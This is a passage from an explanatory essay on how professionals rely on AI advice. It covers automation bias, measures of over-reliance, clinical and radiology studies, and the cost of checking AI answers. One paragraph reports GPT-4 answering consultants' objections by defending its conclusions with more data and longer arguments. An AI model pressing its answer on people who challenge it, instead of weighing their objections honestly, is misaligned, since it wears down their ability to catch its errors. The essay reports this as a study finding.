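Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. CORA was right in 171 of the decisions that the doctors first got wrong, and they switched to its answer in 110 of these, so their relative AI reliance was 110/171, or 64.3%. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these, so their relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6%. They gave up the other 17 right answers after wrong advice, and gave up six more even though CORA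 had given the same answer as they had.

For the same decisions, the simple measure suggests severe over-reliance, an imbalance that Schemmer's rates do not show. The doctors' final answers were right in 90% of the 644 cases where CORA was right, but in only 34% of the 92 cases where it was wrong. The measures differ because in 44 of those 92 cases the doctor was already wrong before seeing CORA's answer, and Schemmer's rates exclude these cases.

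Two rates of about 64% suggest that the doctors used the advice with some judgement. Chanda and colleagues point out that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of looking for evidence oneself, would have pushed self-reliance towards zero. The results change again when the decisions are split by whether the doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive | All |
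|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93/121 (76.9%) | 17/50 (34.0%) | 110/171 (64.3%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor held firm | 8/23 (34.8%) | 23/25 (92.0%) | 31/48 (64.6%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, the doctors gave up their own answer 77% of the time if CORA was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong, so bad advice was almost as persuasive as good advice. When no citation seemed supportive, the figures were 34% and 8%, so the doctors resisted nearly all the bad advice but also rejected most of the good. The averages combine these two patterns and look balanced, but a doctor with the right answer was at real risk of abandoning it when CORA gave a wrong answer with a convincing citation.

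The doctors had good reason to give the citations some weight, because CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the doctors rating a question found a supportive citation, and 65.8% when they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors did not reliably notice when this was the case.

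The lower row of the table is based on only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but they are wide, so its size is uncertain. The cause is less clear, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already doubted her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. The study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from taking a second look.

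Llama-4 Scout is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and even GPT-5 answered 93.0% of questions correctly when Chanda and colleagues ran it in the same system on a larger set. A better model gives doctors less wrong advice. The share of it they resist depends on the doctors, and this study can't show whether that share would rise. Better models also make self-reliance harder to measure, because there are fewer wrong answers to study. If CORA had been wrong 2% of the time instead of 12.5%, and the doctors had been right just as often when it was wrong, the same 736 decisions would have produced about eight cases for the lower row instead of 48.

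### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

All these measures depend on how the answer turned out. But a doctor who follows advice that is 95% likely to be right, and has no way to check it, has chosen sensibly even when the advice proves wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information.

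They were responding to a contradiction in earlier studies. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet researchers who count the wrong recommendations people accepted conclude that people follow it too much. Chanda's doctors also did worse than the AI alone. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, and the doctors who used it were right in 82.6%. The doctors therefore fail Schemmer and colleagues' overall test for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either one alone.

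Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They calculate four scores. The *baseline* is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following oneself. The *benchmark* is the score of a rational decision-maker, who picks the better option in each case. The third is the score of a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so. The fourth is the real person's score.

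The gap between the benchmark and the third score is *reliance loss*, the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the third score and the actual score is *discrimination loss*, the score lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments.

A rough version of this calculation is possible for the 219 decisions in which either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both. It pools all the doctors and treats every changed answer as a switch to CORA's.

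| Way of choosing | Times following CORA | Right answers out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow CORA (baseline) | 219 | 171 |
| Choose perfectly (benchmark) | 171 | 219 |
| Choose perfectly, but follow CORA only as often as the doctors did | 127 | 175 |
| The doctors' actual choices | 127 | 141 |

The doctors fell 78 answers short of perfection. By this count, 44 of the 78 were reliance loss, because the doctors followed CORA too rarely, and 34 were discrimination loss.

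No doctor could have chosen perfectly, however, and the result depends heavily on what information one assumes the doctors could use. Suppose they could use only their impression of the citations. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements with a seemingly supportive citation, and in 50 of the 75 without one. Since CORA was usually right in both groups, a rational doctor would have followed it every time, getting 171 right with a relative self-reliance of zero. That policy would suit only questions like those in the study, for all of which CORA's retrieval system had classified its evidence as sufficient. It did so for fewer than half of the questions in the larger collection from which they came.

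Guo and colleagues deal with the same uncertainty by estimating upper and lower limits for the benchmark. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had improved performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, so advice to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

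In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would have barely improved on the AI alone. Telling participants how accurate the AI was reduced discrimination loss more than showing them a heatmap of the words that influenced its classification did.

The framework can also weight errors by how serious they are, which Schemmer's rates do not. A hospital could give a tenfold overdose far more weight than a wrong textbook reference. But someone has to set those weights and know the right answers.

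### How long a track record has to be

Outside an experiment, a professional has no answer key and must learn partly from her own experience how far to rely on a tool. A short run without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than she might think. If the tool's error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

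After *n* right answers and no errors, she can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After fifty right answers, the limit is 6%. She would need 300 right answers in a row to lower it to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A single error among the first fifty would raise the limit to about 9%.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a risk, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the upper limit is 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and someone who expected the new one to be similar could reasonably put the next patient's risk at about 0.02%.

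Prior knowledge can also justify caution. Suppose independent tests lead a lawyer to expect a 4% error rate from a research tool, and she gives those tests as much weight as finding two errors in fifty answers she checked herself. If she then checks fifty answers and finds no errors, her estimate should be two errors in 100, or 2%, rather than zero.

These figures hold only if she checks every answer and catches every error. If she catches only 40% of errors, like the user in the earlier example, the limit after fifty answers in which she finds no error rises from 6% to about 15% (6% divided by 0.4). She also needs a separate record for each kind of work for her reliance to be specific in Lee and See's sense. To reach a limit of 1% on each of five tasks, she would have to check 1,500 answers and find no errors.

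O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, makes clear that the rule of three requires a constant probability of error. A model update can break that condition because the old record then describes a system she no longer uses. If the provider updates the model every two months and she thoroughly checks five answers a week, she will have about 43 checked answers for each version. Even if all of them are right, the rule's upper limit on the error rate never falls below about 7%. The old record is still some guide to the new version, but an update can lower the average error rate while introducing errors in tasks she has stopped checking.

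Chanda and colleagues chose an open-weight model partly because a clinic can keep it on a fixed version. A firm that uses a model on the provider's servers can instead rerun a set of questions with known answers after each update. If the model answers a hundred questions without error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is still about 3%, and that limit applies only to questions of the same kind.

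## Why reviewers miss errors in mostly correct work

A user learns little from her record of checked answers if she misses most of the errors, as most doctors did in one simulation. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of these on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor corrected all four.

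Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed this last error.

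At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. So at least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine instead of looking for evidence, both when the machine makes a suggestion and when it makes none. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots using computer aids in the 1990s, divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* explains that an *error of commission* is following incorrect advice, and an *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A lawyer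 makes an error of commission if she repeats an AI tool's false account of a case. If the tool leaves a risk out of its list for a contract and she doesn't look for it, she makes an error of omission.

Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to use all the evidence they already have. A reviewer can therefore miss an error even when the document that exposes it is open in front of her.

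An experiment with 27 radiologists shows how strong the tendency toward errors of commission can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked the radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

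| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures concern the readers and say nothing about any real system.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied omission with a real tool made by Lunit. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They had the skill to see most of these cancers, since they had found them without AI.

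Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers attribute the misses to reduced search effort. The readers' eyes did settle on fewer points in these images, but the difference was small (0.44 per second compared with 0.47). Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

The readers coped better with false alarms. In the 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something suspicious, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people may dismiss a false alarm, which would make failing to mark a cancer the more dangerous error. But sensitivity would also have fallen and specificity risen if the readers had simply become more willing to call images normal on the second reading. No group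 read the cases twice without AI, so the tool's failure to mark cancers may not account for the whole 32-point drop.

### Expecting the next answer to be right

A reader who has just found thirty right answers in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and may look at it less closely. If this learned expectation causes people to miss errors, they would catch fewer of them as the run of right answers grows, and they would check a good tool less than a poor one. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build the radiologists' confidence, but they had no group that started without them, so the experiment can't show how much the run contributed.

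Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the second prediction in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Some recruiters received recommendations from a better AI system and others from a worse one. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately. Those with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The systems made simple predictions and predate ChatGPT, but the finding about effort is about how the recruiters behaved.

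A more accurate tool can still improve results when reviewers check it less carefully. The share of answers that reach a client with an error is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer misses 30% of the errors, so that 3% of answers go out wrong. If a new version is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer would have to miss more than 60% of its errors to do worse than before. If it is wrong less than 3% of the time, fewer wrong answers will go out even if the reviewer stops checking. Complacency can therefore cancel a moderate improvement but not a large one, provided the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones.

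### Rare errors and fading attention

Rarity also makes things easier to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of searches that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Researchers have proposed two reasons why people miss rare targets. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, so they never look at part of the picture. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that this typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. A reviewer affected in both ways would finish quickly, raise few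 objections and let doubtful passages through.

The effect also appears in clinical work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. They added them so slowly that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw contained cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases contained cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their group had missed in the clinic.

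The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare the cancers were. In the clinic, the radiologists thought they were treating real patients, while in the laboratory they knew they were in an experiment. But this should have made them more careful in the clinic, so that they missed fewer cancers there. Evans and colleagues therefore think that rarity is the likelier cause.

People are especially likely to miss rare kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the same holds for AI answers, a lawyer used to finding invented cases may still overlook a wrong limitation period, even if her tool often makes other errors.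 Wolfe writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this behaviour, so resolving to be careful may not help much.

All of these were searches of pictures. The rarity of errors should have less effect on an analyst who compares every figure in a memo with the company's filing, because she does not depend on noticing that something looks wrong. It should have more effect on someone who reads the memo through and waits for an error to stand out, as busy reviewers often do.

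Fading vigilance is a separate explanation from the rarity of errors, though people often confuse the two. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that people cannot effectively monitor a machine for rare faults. If her account is right, reviewers will miss more errors towards the end of a session and fewer after a break.

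*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A memo stays on the screen too, so fading vigilance is more likely to affect someone who watches a live AI transcript than someone who reviews a finished document. Biro and colleagues suggested that fading vigilance might explain their results, because most of the drafts were sound. But their doctors handled only 18 messages, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so neither a long session nor very rare errors explain the misses well.

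### Starting from a polished draft

The drafts themselves may have done more to mislead Biro's doctors. People who read an answer before forming their own view tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A doctor who first reads that a child has a stomach virus may see the vomiting as confirmation and never ask what else could cause it.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI system if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, as anchoring predicts. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. Answering before seeing the advice is only partial protection, since the dermatology doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this and still gave up about a third of their correct answers after wrong advice.

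A colleague's wrong draft probably anchors people too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But the stated source can matter. The Greek teachers corrected harsh grades less when the grades were labelled as coming from AI.

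Errors are also harder to notice in a language model's work because its wrong answers are as well written as its right ones. Clear structure and exact figures in a person's memo usually mean that the writer took some care, so readers learn to treat polish as a sign of competence. If they apply this habit to a model's answers, they will probably check a polished answer less than a rough one with the same content.

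Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) offers some evidence of this from 9,830 conversations with its model Claude. When Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a working program, users gave more detailed instructions but questioned the result less. They were about five percentage points less likely to point out missing context, four points less likely to check facts and three points less likely to ask for the reasoning. These differences are small and may reflect the kinds of task for which people request finished items. The conversations also don't record whether users later ran the program or opened the sources, so they understate how much checking took place.

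Challenging the model directly can make a reviewer more likely to miss an error. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants who used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. When the consultants checked its facts, pointed out contradictions or disagreed, GPT-4 often apologised and then defended its conclusion with more data and longer arguments. This finding depends on the model, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. But a newer model that conceded every objection would be no more useful as a check, because it would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. In either case, the consultant needs evidence from outside the conversation.

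### A trial with 44 trained doctors

Doctors who have learned about these risks can still be misled. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written descriptions. The doctors could use conventional reference works and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unchanged. The other 22 received recommendations with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses the doctor had considered,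 the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

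The loss was probably larger in the faulty cases than the average across all cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

However, no group worked without AI. The 14-point gap is between doctors who got good advice and doctors who got bad advice, so part of it may come from help the second group did not get rather than from the errors. Sánchez points out that the trial also had no untrained doctors. The course did not make these doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without the course.

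The researchers planted the errors, so the result depends more on the doctors than on ChatGPT-4o. A stronger model would make fewer such errors, but nothing in the trial suggests that doctors would catch a larger share of them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 doctors, planted errors in recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors who also saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, which suggests that doctors miss errors partly because they don't know which advice to doubt.

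### What expertise protects against

Knowing the subject seems to protect reviewers from AI errors better than knowing about AI. The very experienced radiologists in the table above resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that those further along in their training were much harder to mislead, though the sample was small.

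A much larger experiment found no such advantage. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities for 15 findings. AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened that of others. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited, and skill without AI did not reliably predict it either.

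Yu and colleagues also explain how a study can wrongly conclude that weaker readers gain most. A radiologist who does badly on a case through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. If researchers measure skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker readers will therefore appear to improve more. This pattern appeared in the study's data when the researchers used the same cases, but disappeared when they used separate ones.

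The results for experience don't necessarily conflict, because Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions alone, while Yu and colleagues measured the total effect of all the predictions, most of which were close to the truth. An experienced radiologist may lose less from bad advice but also gain less from good advice, leaving her overall benefit about average.

Expertise can also fail because people do not use it. Dell'Acqua found that the experienced recruiters were mainly responsible for the poor results with the better AI. The British mammogram readers missed cancers they could find unaided, and the Greek teachers left wrong grades in place even though a checklist showed the right answers. Expertise lets a reviewer recognise an error she examines and know what a complete answer should contain, but it does not ensure that she examines the answer.

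### How far the experiments apply to ordinary work

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most professional tools, which exaggerates the total harm from using AI. They affected 22% of the drafts in Biro's study, 30% of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's, 47% of the cases in Taib's and half of the recommendations that Qazi's second group received. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the mammograms correctly. If 3% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had reacted in the same way, the figure would have been about 78%.

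Frequent errors bias the detection rate upward. They give people reason to be suspicious, and they remove the tendency to miss things because they are rare, which Evans and colleagues found in the clinic. Doctors who missed two thirds of the errors when 22% of the drafts were faulty might miss more if only 1% were.

Vignettes probably make reviewers look worse than they are in one way, because a doctor at work can phone the patient, open the record or remember an earlier visit, and any of these might reveal that a draft overlooks a blood clot. But most simulations also leave out the interruptions and full inbox that would make her miss more errors, so the net direction of the bias is unclear.

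*Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer readings of real patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the error in about a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%. They therefore caught about three quarters of the errors, while the doctors in Biro's study caught a third. Clinicians can check this diagnosis by looking at the trace, which may explain part of the difference.

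Another weakness is that Dratsch and colleagues, like Qazi's team, did not compare readers who had AI with readers who had none, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. That makes wrong advice look more harmful than it would if compared with no advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice still reduced accuracy to well below its unaided level, while correct advice greatly improved decisions.

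Whether AI helps overall depends on how these gains and losses add up. In the study by Yu and colleagues, radiologists' probability estimates, on a scale of 0 to 100, improved by an average of 0.68 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth. They worsened by 16.8 points when the AI was wrong by more than 80 points, so one such error cancelled the gain from about 25 good predictions. There were only 371 errors that large, compared with 176,130 good predictions. But smaller errors also did harm, and the average benefit across all the radiologists was close to zero.

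Large trials of image reading have had better results. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI group. Any automation bias among these radiologists was too weak to cancel the benefit.

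Following the machine can improve results if the machine is more accurate than the person. In simulations of Australian breast screening, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* found that automation bias improved the results of single readers but worsened those of systems with several readers, which were more accurate than the AI without its help.

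The gains have been harder to find for written diagnoses. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex vignettes. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently did not accept everything the model wrote, and they would have scored higher if they had accepted more. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains the contrast with screening, though the trial did not test this. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in moments, but a doctor who wants to check a diagnosis written in fluent prose has to redo much of the reasoning.

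## When relying on an imperfect answer is justified

Checking an AI answer takes time and catches only some of the errors, so it pays only if the errors it catches would have cost more than the check. Five quantities determine whether it does:

- *p* is the chance that the answer contains an error.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- *L* is the loss if someone acts on an error.
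- *c* is the verification cost.
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Someone who acts on the answer without checking it loses *pL* on average. Someone who checks it pays *c*, loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* through the errors she misses, and loses (1 − *p*)*fL* through the right answers she spoils. Checking therefore pays when:

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fL*

The left side is the loss that checking prevents, and the right side is the cost of checking. The formula assumes that a spoiled answer does as much damage as an original error, and that only average losses matter. A small firm that one large claim could bankrupt should check more often than the formula suggests.

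Suppose a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise contracts, and 5% of the summaries contain an error. When she checks a summary, she has a 60% chance of catching an error if there is one, and she never introduces a new one. Each check takes an hour of her time, worth $300. If an error would cost the client $50,000, checking saves $1,500 on average (5% × 60% × $50,000), or five times its cost. If an error would cost $2,000, checking saves only $60 on average, so she should use the summary unchecked. The break-even loss is *c*/(*pd*), which here is $300/(5% × 60%), or $10,000.

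These results depend on estimates that she may get wrong. If she catches only 30% of the errors, the break-even loss doubles to $20,000. Risk analysts break a failure down into its frequency, its severity and the chance that someone catches it in time, which correspond to *p*, *L* and *d* (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*). Williams finds that studies of legal AI have measured only frequency, and only for particular tools at single points in time. A lawyer can often estimate severity, because it depends on her client's affairs, but she has little basis for estimating her own detection rate.

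She can also apply the formula to each claim in an answer. In the earlier example of a child who needs morphine, suppose a doctor's time is worth $3 a minute. The dose takes one minute to check and has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and an overdose would cost $500,000. The textbook reference takes ten minutes to check and has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that error would cost $20. If the doctor catches 95% of errors, checking the dose saves an average of $2,375 for $3 of her time, while checking the reference saves an average of 95 cents for $30. She should check the dose and not the reference, even though the reference is ten times as likely to be wrong.

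The person who checks an answer is often not the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. A lawyer on a fixed fee loses an hour by checking, while her client bears most of the loss from an error. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because an unchecked error can bring them court sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation. A fine alone would rarely be enough to make them check. At the rates in the contract example, the threat of a $2,500 fine like the one in Delaware justifies only $75 worth of checking, even if the court notices every error. Many lawyers evidently do not check, since a database that Williams cites lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal matters.

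People outside the profession may catch almost none of the AI's errors. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay written with the help of AI tools, describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims the answer and acts on it. Stein accepts that skipping the check can be efficient, given the effort it takes, but points out that such users may not know what a sound answer looks like. Rereading the answer would take the office worker time and reveal almost nothing. The only useful check is to ask a lawyer, which is worth the fee only if the clause matters enough.

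### Better tools and harmful reviews

People tend to check a more accurate tool less closely, which can cancel the gain in accuracy. Suppose 10% of one tool's answers contain errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 2% of answers still contain errors after review. A second tool makes errors in 4% of its answers, but reviewers catch only 40% of them, which leaves errors in 2.4%. If checking an answer costs $300, it is worthwhile for the first tool when an error would cost more than $3,750, but for the second only when an error would cost more than $18,750.

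Reviewers can also introduce errors. If a tool is wrong 4% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but spoils 3% of its right answers, 4.48% of answers are wrong after the review, so the review would be harmful even if it took no time or money. It would reduce errors only if the reviewer spoiled fewer than 2.5% of the right answers, and this limit falls as tools improve. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who still catches 60% of errors would do harm by spoiling one right answer in 150.

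In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors first answered alone, but their final answers can be treated as reviews of the AI system CORA. By this measure, they caught 34% of CORA's errors but changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Case | AI answers with errors | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse tool, close review | 10% | 80% | 0% | 2.0% |
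| Better tool, looser review | 4% | 40% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Better tool, reviewer who spoils answers | 4% | 60% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Dermatology doctors with CORA | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% |

The doctors still did much better with CORA than without it, but letting these doctors revise CORA's answers would have made the answers worse. The questions were multiple-choice and there was no patient to examine, so the doctors could add little that CORA could not have found in a textbook.

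In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring of Purdue University describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI system's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode the system even when it gave a 95% chance, and where it was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own knowledge. The system was a classifier, not a language model, but this kind of overconfidence comes from the person reading the advice.

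### The argument for following the AI

If reviewers make good answers worse, perhaps they should stop overruling the AI. The argument for deference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the AI makes fewer errors than the professional.
2. When two sources disagree, one should follow the source that makes fewer errors.
3. When the AI and the professional disagree on such a question, the professional should therefore follow the AI.

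Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, the professional is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26% of questions, with the AI right on 18% of all questions and the professional right on 8%. A professional who always kept her own answer would therefore be wrong in 69% of the disagreements.

AI makes fewer errors than professionals on a growing number of tasks. An early example comes from the trial of 50 doctors mentioned above, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 alone outscored doctors with or without its help, and its lead over doctors working without AI was 16 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The estimate for GPT-4 alone was imprecise because it came from only three runs through the six cases. The researchers had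 also refined their prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had to write their own within an hour.

Better design closed much of the gap between doctors and AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion before answering and 82% if they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its results section, and its score was not significantly different from that of the doctors who used it. Doctors who answered first improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion and made them worse in 12.

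In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors made treatment decisions in five cases, and AI help also improved scores here. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews all three trials, notes that the doctors with GPT-4 took longer in this trial. Doctors with AI did not clearly outscore the AI alone in any of the three. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the premise about accuracy is probably stronger now, at least for written cases like these.

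### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

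When the AI alone outperformed the humans alone, combining them produced worse results than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When the humans alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). One research team used the same design and an equally accurate AI on three tasks, two of which show this contrast. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

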